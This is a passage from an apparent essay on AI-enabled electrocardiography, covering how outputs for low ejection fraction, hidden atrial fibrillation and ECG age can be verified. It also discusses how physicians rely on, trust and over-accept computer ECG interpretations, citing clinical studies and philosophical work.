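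Most of those events were deaths from any cause, and the rates of heart attack and stroke did not differ clearly between the groups. After Alrumayh and colleagues adjusted for age, kidney disease and other characteristics, the hazard ratio fell from 2.52 to 1.71. About half of the excess risk therefore came from things a physician could have learned from the medical record.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Predicts Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Future Cardiovascular Outcomes*, found a similar pattern in Taipei. Patients whose ejection fraction was 35% or less by the network's estimate but above 50% on the echocardiogram died at 1.46 times the rate of patients for whom both were above 50%. Low estimates were also associated with new diabetes and new kidney disease, which a weak left ventricle doesn't easily explain. These findings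 can help a physician identify patients at risk, but they are weaker evidence that the network had detected the beginnings of a low ejection fraction in particular.

These findings make the term "false positive" ambiguous and could make a model impossible to refute. Suppose the software flags a 58-year-old woman, and an echocardiogram a week later shows a normal ejection fraction of 60%. If the output meant that her ejection fraction was low on the day of the ECG, it was wrong. But her cardiologist could say that the software has found early disease and, if her scan is normal again a year later, that the disease is developing slowly. If the output predicts disease without a deadline, no scan can show that it is wrong.

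The solution is to fix what the output means before the scan. A scan can refute a claim about the present within days. "Her ejection fraction will fall below 40% within a year" can also be refuted, but that takes a year and a second scan, and on the Leipzig figures the claim would be wrong for about 91 of every 100 patients with a high score. "Her risk is higher than that of other patients" may well be true, but her own echocardiograms cannot test it, since most people at higher risk stay well. Developers who count true positives as detections and false positives as early warnings are changing the claim after seeing the result.

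The product that Carter and colleagues tested reports whether the ejection fraction is 40% or less, and a good echocardiogram in the same week shows whether that is right. If the echocardiogram shows otherwise, the output was wrong, even though the patient may still need follow-up.

### Why a short recording cannot rule out atrial fibrillation

A physician can confirm hidden atrial fibrillation by recording an episode. According to *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (2025), the diagnosis requires an ECG that shows the arrhythmia for at least 30 seconds. Any competent reader can recognize the arrhythmia on that recording, but not on the tracing that the model analyzed.

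A recording without an episode is much weaker evidence, because the patient could have had one the week before or the week after. How much weaker depends on how often the episodes occur. For example, if a hypothetical patient has one episode every 60 days on average, at random times, and each lasts long enough for a monitor to record it, the chance of recording at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−t/60).

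Suppose also that the probability of hidden atrial fibrillation after a positive output is 26%, and that everyone with the condition has episodes at this rate. The table shows how far a negative recording lowers that probability.

| Length of monitoring | Chance of catching an episode if the patient has the condition | Probability of the condition after a negative recording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3% | 25% |
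| 14 days | 21% | 22% |
| 30 days | 39% | 18% |
| 180 days | 95% | 2% |

When episodes are rare, two weeks of monitoring without one is only weak evidence that the output is wrong, while six months without one comes close to refuting it. Two weeks would be enough for a patient who has an episode every other day. But the physician doesn't know how often episodes occur, because nobody has recorded one yet.

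Real screening programs also find more atrial fibrillation when they monitor for longer. *Systematic, randomized atrial fibrillation screening using detailed phenotyping* summarizes two. The STROKESTOP trial had people aged 75 or 76 take brief recordings with a handheld device for two weeks, and found new atrial fibrillation in 3.0%. The LOOP study implanted recorders in people aged 70 to 90 who had another risk factor for stroke, and found it in 32%. The participants differed too, so longer monitoring doesn't explain the whole gap.

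The LOOP result also shows that a confirmed output can be weak evidence that a model works. If a recorder finds atrial fibrillation in a third of people like those in LOOP, a model that flagged them at random would seem to be right a third of the time. To show that the model does better than chance, researchers have to monitor patients with negative outputs for just as long and compare how often atrial fibrillation is found in each group.

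Very long monitoring has the same problem that Isleyen and Bulut raised about late echocardiograms. A first episode recorded three years after the ECG doesn't fully confirm the output, because the patient may have had hidden atrial fibrillation all along or may have developed it only a month before the episode. An early negative recording doesn't refute the output either.

Anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation but can cause bleeding. *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients* (Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) notes that large trials found no benefit from giving these drugs to everyone who has had an unexplained stroke. A physician who prescribes them based on an unconfirmed output may therefore expose a patient to the risk of bleeding without benefit.

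### Studies of hidden atrial fibrillation

The same paper describes the original Mayo Clinic model. Attia and colleagues counted a patient as positive if at least one ECG in the clinic's archive showed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm. They counted a patient as negative if no ECG showed either rhythm and the medical record had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. They left out patients who had the diagnosis but no ECG to support it.

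In the test group of 36,280 patients, 8.4% were positive. Using one normal-rhythm tracing per patient, the model had a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%. About 26% of its positive outputs were therefore correct, which is the starting probability used in the example above.

The tracings given to the model didn't show these patients' arrhythmia, but the clinic had already recorded it or was about to. More than half of the normal-rhythm tracings from positive patients were recorded within a week of the first ECG that showed the arrhythmia. Screening patients with no known episodes is harder, and good results on the archive don't guarantee good results in screening.

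The negative labels are also unreliable, as Attia and colleagues acknowledge. Some patients labeled negative probably had unrecorded atrial fibrillation, so some of the apparent false positives may have been correct. But even if 3% of these patients had it, the share that STROKESTOP found in much older people, and the model flagged 79% of them, the positive predictive value would rise only from 26% to about 35%, and most positive outputs would still be wrong.

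A better test is to monitor people who have no known arrhythmia. Noseworthy and colleagues did this in *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022). They recruited 1,003 patients with risk factors for stroke and an average age of 74, and used the model to divide them into high-risk and low-risk groups. Both groups wore a continuous monitor for up to 30 days, with an average of 22.

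The monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 high-risk patients (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 low-risk patients (1.6%). Since both groups wore monitors, the difference is good evidence that the output carries information about undiscovered atrial fibrillation. But the other 585 high-risk patients had no recorded episode, and three weeks of monitoring can't show which of them the model got wrong and which had their next episode after monitoring ended.

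Noseworthy's team also compared the participants with similar patients who had not enrolled. Over about ten months, physicians diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk participants and in 3.6% of the comparable patients in usual care. The study did not assign patients to monitoring at random, so people who agreed to wear a monitor may have differed from those who didn't. The comparison also combines the benefit of closer monitoring with the benefit of choosing the right people to monitor.

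Newer studies are less clear-cut. *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation* reports seven days of monitoring in 362 people at a Japanese health-check center, which found only 11 cases of atrial fibrillation. The odds of having it were 9.4 times as high among people not classified as low-risk as among those who were. But the group not classified as low-risk included people who weren't in normal rhythm during the ECG and whom the model couldn't assess. Without them, the odds ratio fell to 4.9, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 27, so the study can't rule out that the odds were the same in both groups.

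*Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* compared a model's estimates of left atrial function from old ECGs with 14 days of monitoring an average of six years later. The fifth of participants with the worst estimated function included half of those in whom the monitors found atrial fibrillation, but only 14% of that group had it, and the AUC was 0.66. Because of the long gap, this tests the model's ability to forecast a condition more than its ability to detect one already present.

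Performance may be lower in the general population than in the Mayo Clinic archive. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye, 2026) cites one population study in which the AUC was about 0.62, compared with 0.87 in the archive.

In July 2025, Taiwan's National Defense Medical Center started a randomized trial, *Leveraging AI-ECG Technology for Early Notification and Tracking of AF Development*, to test whether AI-ECG alerts help physicians choose patients for continuous monitoring. The center plans to enroll 14,726 participants. The trial's target includes other findings besides atrial fibrillation, such as 500 or more premature atrial beats in a day. This broader definition will make a positive output easier to confirm, but a patient with many premature beats doesn't necessarily have atrial fibrillation.

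Cheaper long-term monitoring would make these outputs easier to refute. In *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), Dutch researchers randomly assigned people aged 65 or over with an elevated risk of stroke to six months with a smartwatch or to standard care. Among the 437 participants, 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the standard-care group were newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, according to epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026). The trial didn't use an AI-ECG model to select participants, but six months with a watch worn most of the time would be a far stronger check on a positive output than two weeks with a patch, and it wouldn't require an implant.

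### ECG age has a known answer to the wrong question

A physician can check an ECG age against the patient's date of birth in seconds, but the check is of little use because the medical interest lies in the difference between ECG age and actual age. If a 60-year-old gets an ECG age of 72, the heart might have aged faster than usual, or the network might just be 12 years off.

Some gaps between ECG age and actual age arise because a model trained to keep its average error small pulls uncertain estimates toward the average age of its training patients. In an invented example, that average is 60 and the correlation between estimated and actual age is 0.84. If the relationship is linear, the average estimate for people of age A is about 60 + 0.84² × (A − 60). Thirty-year-olds then get an average ECG age of 39, and 80-year-olds get 74. A 30-year-old with an ECG age of 39 is typical for that network,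 though the result looks like nine years of extra aging. Developers can correct for this by comparing each patient with others of the same age, and a physician would need to know whether they have done so.

No examination can then show whether the corrected gap is right, because researchers have no agreed reference test for biological age. A blood-based estimate would come from a second model, and if the two estimates differed, the physician wouldn't know which was right.

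A repeat ECG can reveal some errors, but not all. If the same patient gets an ECG age of 72 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday, at least one result must be wrong as a measure of biological age, because biological age can't fall by 11 years in a day. Two results of 72 would show that the estimate is stable, but both could be wrong by the same amount.

Researchers can still test whether the gap between ECG age and actual age predicts anything across groups of patients. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that patients whose ECG age exceeded their actual age had higher rates of high blood pressure, coronary artery disease and low ejection fraction. This suggests that the gap carries information about health. But a physician can measure blood pressure with a cuff and ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, so the gap would have to predict something beyond what these tests show.

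Death is the obvious outcome to use, since it is unambiguous and matters to patients. Suppose researchers follow two groups of 1,000 people aged 65, one with an ECG age of 75 and the other with an ECG age of 65. Within a year, 30 people die in the first group and 20 in the second. If the difference persists in larger groups and after adjustment for known diseases, ECG age is a useful predictor of death.

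A physician still couldn't tell from this result whether a particular patient's ECG age was right. Of the 1,000 people with the older ECG age, 970 survived the year, but that doesn't show their ECG ages were wrong. The 30 deaths don't confirm the output either, since about 20 people would have died at the lower rate. The result also wouldn't show that the network measures aging, because a scar from an old heart attack could change the tracing and shorten the patient's life without the rest of the heart being any older.

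A direct prediction of death is more testable because it specifies an event and a period. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* (Musa and Musa, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI-ECG models for these outcomes and found AUCs and similar measures of 0.70 to 0.89 for mortality. The review excluded ECG-age models, so these figures don't measure how well ECG age predicts death.

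Their review does show that outcomes can count against a claim about a group. The PreOpNet model, which predicts death within 30 days of a medical procedure, had an AUC of 0.83 in its original test group but 0.71 in 6,098 high-risk surgical patients in Basel. If a model predicts a 5% risk of death within a month for each of 1,000 patients and 100 of them die in that time, its predictions were too low for that group. "Your heart is 75" can't be tested this way until someone converts it into a risk over a specific period.

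In their 2026 review of AI-ECG, Shaulian and colleagues rate the evidence for low ejection fraction as the most mature and describe the evidence for many other uses as retrospective or exploratory. More patients and better networks could make ECG age a stronger predictor, but there would still be no reference test to check it against.

### The three outputs side by side

| Output | Reference test | Time to an answer | Main cost | What a negative result proves |
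|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | Echocardiogram | Days | About nine scans per case found at 2% prevalence, two or three at 10% | The ejection fraction is not low now, unless the reading is borderline; it may still fall later |
| Hidden atrial fibrillation | Rhythm monitoring until an episode appears | Days if an episode comes soon; months or years if none does | Weeks with a patch, months with a watch or an implanted recorder | Very little after a few days, much more after several months |
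| ECG age as an estimate of actual age | Date of birth | Seconds | None | The estimate is wrong as an age, which leaves its medical meaning open |
| ECG age as biological age | None agreed; researchers can compare later disease and death across groups | Years | Follow-up of large groups | A failed prediction counts against the model, but cannot show whether one patient's result was wrong |

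## Verification, reliance and trust

An echocardiogram can show within days that a low-ejection-fraction output was wrong, but the physician has to decide what to do before then. Ordering the scan is itself a decision based on the output, and so is not ordering one after a negative output. To judge such decisions, it helps to distinguish verification (finding out whether an output is right), reliance (acting on it) and trust (being willing to act on it without finding out).

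### Three definitions

Verification means finding out whether one particular output is correct. An echocardiogram in the same week can verify an output about low ejection fraction. A study in which the model was right about 84% of patients doesn't show whether it is right about the next one.

Reliance means acting on an output, whatever the user believes about it, and it comes in degrees. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticizes experiments that record only whether a clinician accepted or rejected a machine's advice. Clinicians may follow part of the advice or treat it as a reason to look further, and even wrong advice can prompt a useful test.

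Trust means a willingness to rely on a source without checking the particular output. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a similar definition from automation research, a willingness to rely on a system under uncertainty or vulnerability. The expert panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed on a definition that centers on giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. Some philosophers require much more than this for trust.

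The three can come apart, as they do for four imaginary physicians who each receive a positive output for low ejection fraction.

| What the physician does | Verifies the output | Relies on it | Trusts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the software is useless, but orders an echocardiogram because hospital rules require one | Yes, once the scan is done | Yes | No |
| Has found the software dependable and starts heart-failure drugs without a scan | No | Yes | Yes |
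| Would normally act on the output, but already has yesterday's echocardiogram | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thinks the software is useless and ignores the output | No | No | No |

A clinician who orders an echocardiogram because of an output is relying on that output and also taking a step toward verifying it. Prescribing an anticoagulant for unconfirmed atrial fibrillation, or telling a 60-year-old that she has the heart of a 72-year-old, relies on the output without helping to verify it.

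### Explanations and the maze

Software might make its outputs easier to check by explaining them. *In Search of Verifiability*, by the computer scientists Fok and Weld (2023), argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They think that, for a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the software works.

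In their main example, a person has to decide whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person can only accept the answer blindly or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws its path, the person can trace it. The answer is right if the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, however the system found it. If the line crosses a wall, the person still has to solve the maze, because one bad path doesn't prove that no good path exists.

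A reliable check lets a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, and a person, Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone. If Avery can always recognize when the system is right, Avery accepts those answers and works out the rest, so their joint accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. If Avery knows only the two track records, Avery does best by ignoring the system and staying at 80%. A check helps even more with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an ejection fraction is low, because anyone who knows that the answer is wrong also knows the right one.

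Fok and Weld support their argument with a survey of 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's advice. Usually it showed how strongly each input had influenced the prediction. In 21 of these 24 tasks, people with AI advice did not outperform both the unaided person and the AI system. In the other three they did, but also when they saw only the advice and a confidence score. In the remaining five tasks, one on maze solving and four on answering questions, the explanation allowed a check, and people with AI advice outperformed both.

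The pattern fits the theory well, and the form of the explanation doesn't account for it, since written rationales appear among both the successes and the failures. But Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves after the results were out, and the tasks differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check. Only one of the 29 was medical. It concerned sepsis treatment and was among the failures.

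The theory explains why the old ECG software's reasons were useful. When a program prints that two waves add up to 39 millimetres, a physician can check the claim with a ruler, much as the person in the maze example can trace the path. A heat map over the T wave in aVR doesn't let the physician check a low-ejection-fraction output this way, since some people with abnormal T waves have hearts that pump well.

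The output can also be right for a bad reason. If the heat map highlights a burst of electrical interference, the physician has grounds to discount the output, but the patient may still have a low ejection fraction. The tracing doesn't contain everything needed to settle the question. An echocardiogram can settle it by measuring the ejection fraction independently, but if every output needed one, the model wouldn't save any scans.

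### One wrong output, judged in two ways

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which people should follow the machine when they can expect it to do better than they would. Nobody can apply the outcome-graded standard until the result is known, and it can lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. If a lender relies on the same prediction for two loan applicants with identical files, and only one defaults, that reliance counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

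Suppose a family physician orders an ECG for a 62-year-old woman who gets slightly breathless on stairs. The tracing looks unremarkable, but the product that Carter and colleagues tested gives a positive output. The physician orders an echocardiogram, which four days later shows an ejection fraction of 58%, so the output was wrong.

By the outcome standard, the physician relied too much on the software. If the scan had shown 35%, the same decision would have been appropriate.

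Under the strategy standard, the verdict depends on what the physician could expect on the day of the ECG. In Carter's study, the product flagged 84.5% of the patients with a low ejection fraction. Before training, the cardiologists in Katsushika's study recognized 37.4% of such patients by eye. The studies used different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it gives the physician little reason to prefer her own impression of the tracing.

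However, Fok and Weld define the strategy standard by expected accuracy, and accuracy alone would tell her to reject the output. Only 30.5% of positive outputs in Carter's study were correct, so a physician who declared every one of them wrong would be right 69.5% of the time. Ordering the scan makes sense because the two possible mistakes do unequal harm. If p is the probability of a low ejection fraction, M the harm of missing it and C the cost of an unnecessary scan, the scan is worthwhile when

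p × M > (1 − p) × C

With p at 30.5%, a scan is justified if missing the condition is at least 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. In a screening program where 2% of people have the condition, missing it has to be about 9.5 times as bad. A missed failing heart can be fatal and an ultrasound examination is harmless, so the scan is easy to justify in the first setting and probably in the second, though a health system also needs the money and staff.

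By the same reasoning, other responses to the output would have been wrong. If the physician had started heart-failure drugs without a scan, she would have been following a policy that treats about seven people without the condition for every three with it, even though a scan could tell them apart. If she had ignored the output, her decision would have counted as correct under the outcome standard, but only because she was lucky.

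According to Fok and Weld, people can base their expectations on several things, including the machine's past performance, the features of the case and the advice itself. In Carter's study, 98.4% of negative outputs were correct, so a physician could reasonably accept negative outputs and check positive ones. But this strategy depends on the study's figures, which may not hold in her clinic.

### The argument that responsible use is impossible

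A simple argument seems to rule out these models altogether:

1. A physician uses an output responsibly only after checking that it is correct.
2. Nobody can check these outputs on the tracing.
3. Therefore, nobody can use them responsibly.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, come close to this position when discussing software that screens photographs of the retina. Some systems return only a decision on whether to refer the patient, so the clinician has nothing to check it against. They write that matching one's reliance to what an output deserves is then "impossible in principle".

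As stated, the argument has a gap because it requires some kind of check but rules out only a check on the tracing. A physician can check for low ejection fraction with an echocardiogram. The gap would close if no check existed, which is false for low ejection fraction but true, for now, of ECG age as a measure of biological age. Requiring a check before the physician takes any action would also close it, but would forbid ordering the echocardiogram that provides the check.

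The argument is stronger against negative outputs, because physicians who scan only patients with positive outputs never verify the negative ones. At 2% prevalence, about three in every 1,000 negative outputs from the 2019 Mayo network would be wrong. If responsible use requires checking every output, these physicians act irresponsibly with every patient they leave unscanned. But without the model, most of those patients would probably not have been scanned either, nor would most of the patients it correctly flagged.

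### Troponin and the reliabilist defence

Physicians do not check every result before acting on it. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle, and a high level can indicate a heart attack. An emergency physician cannot confirm a troponin result by examining the patient or the tube of blood. She considers it together with the symptoms and the ECG, and she may repeat the test a few hours later, mainly to see whether the level is changing, but she acts on the result without verifying it. Calling this irresponsible would mean calling most uses of laboratory results irresponsible.

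A natural reply is that she is justified because the test is reliable. Some philosophers defend opaque medical software in the same way. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes Alex John London's 2019 argument that anyone who wants people to trust a system must make its accuracy, compared with the available alternatives, a central concern.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, software calculates chemotherapy doses, and hospital staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right without being able to follow the calculation.

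Developers can gather evidence that the software is reliable by comparing its answers with known solutions and experimental data. Engineers call the comparison with known solutions "verification", but it doesn't verify the output for a particular patient. Developers can also test whether a result depends on quirks of the model, review its past successes and failures, and ask experts for their judgment. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. A second program that displays how the first one works may be just as opaque, so the user has to take its display on faith.

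Whether an ECG product is right "most of the time" depends on which outputs are counted. Carter's product gave the correct output for 84% of patients overall, but most of its positive outputs were wrong. Reliabilism therefore supports believing a negative output from this product, but not a positive one. After a positive output, a physician in a similar setting can justifiably believe that the chance of a low ejection fraction has risen from about 8% to about 30%, which is enough to justify ordering a scan.

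Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. Two physicians can both accept an algorithm's prediction that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, but one may give antibiotics at once while the other may wait for symptoms to avoid exposing the baby to side effects.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, that a system can be reliable in one place and time and unreliable in another. They imagine an algorithm that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep overstating how severe these patients' cancers are. Some would have unnecessary surgery, and nobody could easily tell. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomized trials would reveal this kind of overtreatment.

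The objection is serious for AI-ECG models. The Stanford network, for instance, did much worse in the UK Biobank than at Stanford. A physician who knew only the Stanford figure would have had a justified belief about how well the model worked for Stanford's patients, but the figure would have been a poor guide to how well it worked for the British volunteers.

Véliz and colleagues also consider the comparison with aspirin, which physicians used long before anyone understood how it worked. They reply that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. This difference matters less for the diagnostic systems that Hanhart and Zohar describe, which stay fixed once regulators clear them. But the patients and the recording equipment can still change.

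### Where the laboratory comparison fails

A troponin result supports the claim that the blood sample contains a certain concentration of troponin and the separate claim that the patient is having a heart attack. The laboratory vouches for the concentration, and the physician judges what it means. A low-ejection-fraction output has no such intermediate measurement, because even a perfectly calculated score isn't the amount of anything in the patient.

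Laboratory staff also know what their instrument responds to. The troponin test uses antibodies that bind to the protein, so the staff can work out what might interfere, such as unusual antibodies in the patient's blood. A physician who doubts a result can ask them to rerun the sample or try another manufacturer's test. Nobody can work out what might interfere with a neural network in the same way without knowing which features of the tracing it uses.

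Calibration also differs. Laboratory staff run samples with known concentrations through the instrument and adjust it until the readings match. A hospital could try something similar with stored tracings from patients whose ejection fraction it knows, but unchanged software will normally give the same score for the same file every time. This check might expose a faulty update, but not a new filter on the ECG machine or a different mix of patients, because neither changes the stored tracings.

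Laboratories also run control samples routinely and hold back patients' results when the controls give wrong readings, so they can catch a faulty instrument within a day, before many physicians have acted on its results. A hospital that compares AI-ECG outputs with later echocardiograms would take much longer to notice a problem, especially among patients with negative outputs, few of whom get a scan.

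Responsible use does not require a check of every output. Physicians can act on a troponin result without checking it because other people have made errors unlikely and would probably notice if errors became common. A more defensible requirement is either a check of the output or good evidence that such outputs are right often enough for the action in question, in similar patients and on similar equipment.

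On that premise, a physician can defend ordering an echocardiogram after a positive output. She can also defend not ordering one after a negative output, if the patient has no other reason for a scan and the model works well in her hospital. She would struggle to defend changing a patient's treatment because of an ECG age, since the evidence doesn't show how often ECG age is right about biological age.

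### Whether a machine can be trusted

Hatherley accepts that an AI system can be reliable but denies that anyone can trust it. He imagines a burglar, Stan, who has noticed that Jane is out of her house from nine to seven every Monday. Stan relies on her being out again next week, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. By contrast, a patient who has seen the same doctor for 15 years trusts that doctor to help with his pain.

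Philosophers explain the difference between reliance and trust in several ways. Hatherley cites Annette Baier and Karen Jones, who think trust involves counting on the other person's goodwill, and Russell Hardin, who thinks it involves believing that the other person takes one's interests into account. On other accounts, we trust people when we think they ought to do something and we can blame them if they don't. A machine has no goodwill and we cannot blame it, so trusting it is a mistake on all these accounts.

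Hatherley worries about software so accurate that physicians have to defer to it, because patients would then depend on something they cannot trust. He doesn't object to thermometers and stethoscopes, because patients who rely on them still place their trust in the physician who interprets the results. An AI-ECG output that leads to an echocardiogram is closer to the thermometer, since the physician still has a scan to interpret, whereas an ECG age leaves the physician with less to contribute.

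Hanhart and Zohar adopt a thinner notion of trust from Ferrario and colleagues, on which trusting a medical AI system means relying on it while monitoring it less. Hatherley rejects that account in *Data over dialogue* (2025) because it can't distinguish trust from mere reliance. On that account, Stan would seem to trust Jane if he stopped watching her house and went ahead with his plan. *Intentional machines* locates trust partly in the intentions that people build into a system.

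Both sides of this argument allow a physician to rely on the software when deciding whether to order a scan, so their disagreement matters little for that decision. It matters more when an output harms someone. Hanhart and Zohar conclude that trust belongs with the developer, the regulator and the hospital, who make commitments and can be held accountable for breaking them. They add that trust in these parties doesn't by itself justify relying on the output for a particular patient.

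One of their reasons is that accuracy figures describe populations, while the physician must decide about one patient. This is equally true of the sensitivity and specificity of a troponin test. Their point about systematic errors is a better reason for caution. A tired cardiologist misreads some tracings more or less at random. If a model does badly with recordings from one type of ECG machine, it may fail many of the patients recorded on it, in every hospital that uses that model and machine together.

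### What clinicians told interviewers

Two research groups interviewed clinicians about these questions between December 2023 and April 2024. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues spoke to 23 British clinicians from seven hospitals and three general practices. Eight worked in emergency medicine and five in cardiology.

Most of them distrusted the ECG software they already had. One called it "dangerous", and others said their teachers had told them to ignore it. A junior doctor recalled being "terrified" when a machine printed "STEMI", a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment, above a tracing on which the doctor could not find one.

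Most of the clinicians did not need to know how future AI software would reach its answers, as long as it was highly accurate. An emergency physician said, "I actually want to know less," explaining that clinicians already have too much to take in. A few wanted explanations, for example to learn a system's weaknesses or to reassure patients.

The two attitudes are compatible, because the clinicians judged both kinds of software by accuracy. But they had learned to distrust the old software by checking its statements against the tracing and finding mistakes. They would have fewer chances to find mistakes in a model that reports conditions they cannot see on the tracing, and might trust it more for that reason alone.

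The study has clear limits for this purpose. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists and word of mouth, and half of the interviews lasted 21 minutes or less. The published example of the pictures shown to participants uses color to mark a normal or prolonged QT interval, which a physician can measure on the tracing. Clinicians who don't ask for an explanation of a QT warning might still want one for a result they can't check.

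Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 physicians in the Stockholm region, four of them in cardiology. All read ECGs daily or almost daily, but none had used an AI-ECG model, so they described what they expected. Other researchers have held focus groups with clinicians who had used one. Earlier participants referred eight of the 12, and colleagues who know each other may share opinions.

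The Stockholm physicians disagreed about the laboratory comparison. One thought full transparency might be neither feasible nor necessary, citing troponin as a precedent, but still wanted to know which part of the ECG an algorithm had considered. Another would accept a result for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, without an explanation, but wanted "more solid evidence" before relying on software that suggested atrial fibrillation. A physician can get that evidence by looking at the tracing if the arrhythmia is present on it, but for hidden atrial fibrillation, getting it could take months of monitoring.

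A third view was that developers have to validate the software and make clear when a physician may rely on it instead of reading the tracing or asking a colleague. Allgårdh and colleagues similarly suggest that opacity may matter less ethically than whether an output is well validated, comes with a statement of its uncertainty and has someone clearly responsible for it.

### What a signature could attest

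One of the Stockholm physicians, who refused to use the current software, said that an AI output "must function like a laboratory result". It should arrive in the physician's inbox and count as valid only after the physician has weighed it against the other clinical information and signed it. The physician who signs would also be responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

The table compares what a physician with the tracing and the patient's record, but no echocardiogram, could honestly attest by signing an old statement about voltage and by signing a new output.

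| Claim | "Voltage criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy" | "Low ejection fraction" |
|---|---|---|
| The recording is usable and belongs to this patient | Yes | Yes |
| The software measured the tracing correctly | Yes, with a ruler | No, the output gives no measurement to repeat |
| The statement is correct | Yes, as a claim about voltage | No |
| The patient resembles those in the validation studies | Not needed to check the voltage | Yes, if the hospital has the details of the studies |
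| The next step suits this patient | Yes | Yes |

A physician who signs for a troponin result attests only that she has seen it and considered what to do. The laboratory attested the concentration when it released the result. If a hospital sends AI-ECG outputs to the same inbox without anyone vouching for their accuracy, her signature can seem to vouch for it too. Hanhart and Zohar warn that a system that gives clinicians no way to follow up their doubts turns them into "signatories".

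It is reasonable to hold the physician responsible for the next step. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. It is much less reasonable to hold her responsible for the correctness of an output she could not test. Even if the law requires human oversight, her signature doesn't make the output more accurate.

The wording of what she signs therefore matters. Suppose she signs the 2026 product's positive outputs in a screening program where 2% of patients have a low ejection fraction. About nine in ten of those outputs would be false positives, so she would usually be wrong if her signature confirmed a low ejection fraction. She could have good grounds for every signature if it instead confirmed that the patient should have an echocardiogram.

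## Physicians and wrong rule-based statements

A physician can check a statement about voltage by measuring the waves before signing it, but may not do so. Since the 1990s, researchers have given physicians tracings with wrong computer readings attached, and many physicians accepted readings that the tracing contradicted. Much of the evidence for automation bias in ECG reading comes from these studies, in which a competent reader could have rejected the wrong readings.

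Many physicians would misread the tracing even without a computer. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a review of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, in which average accuracy at reading ECGs was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents (physicians in specialist training), 69% for practicing physicians and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. A physician who misreads an ECG that has a wrong computer statement may therefore have made the mistake anyway. Researchers have to compare readings made with and without the statement to determine its effect.

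### Readings with and without the computer

Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, made this comparison with 40 family physicians and general internists in and around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Each physician evaluated ten short case descriptions with ECGs, all based on real visits. A random half of the physicians also received the computer's reports.

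The physicians with reports agreed more often with the diagnosis from the original visit, especially in two cases where the report named an uncommon condition. When the report was wrong, they were also more likely to make the same wrong diagnosis. They spent an average of 15 seconds less on each ECG, a 25% decrease from about a minute. They may have searched the tracing less thoroughly after reading the report, or just recognized the answer sooner.

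Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* in 2003. Thirty residents read 23 tracings with or without a computer diagnosis, and wrong advice significantly influenced them, according to *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017).

Novotny's team then ran a much larger experiment at a university hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. They recruited 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology. Each fellow read the same 100 tracings three times, with four weeks between rounds, for a total of 9,000 readings. In one round, the tracings came without a diagnosis. In another, each came with one proposed diagnosis, and the team had deliberately made half of these wrong. In the last round, the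 fellows chose from four proposals, one of which was correct.

| Single proposal | Cardiology fellows who accepted it | Other fellows who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Wrong | 30.7% | 42.3% |

Some fellows would have made the same mistakes unaided, but both groups did significantly worse with wrong proposals than with none. The fellows from other specialties seem to have deferred more to wrong proposals, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The two groups were about equally accurate when the proposal was correct, so the cardiology fellows' extra training helped only when they weren't shown the right answer.

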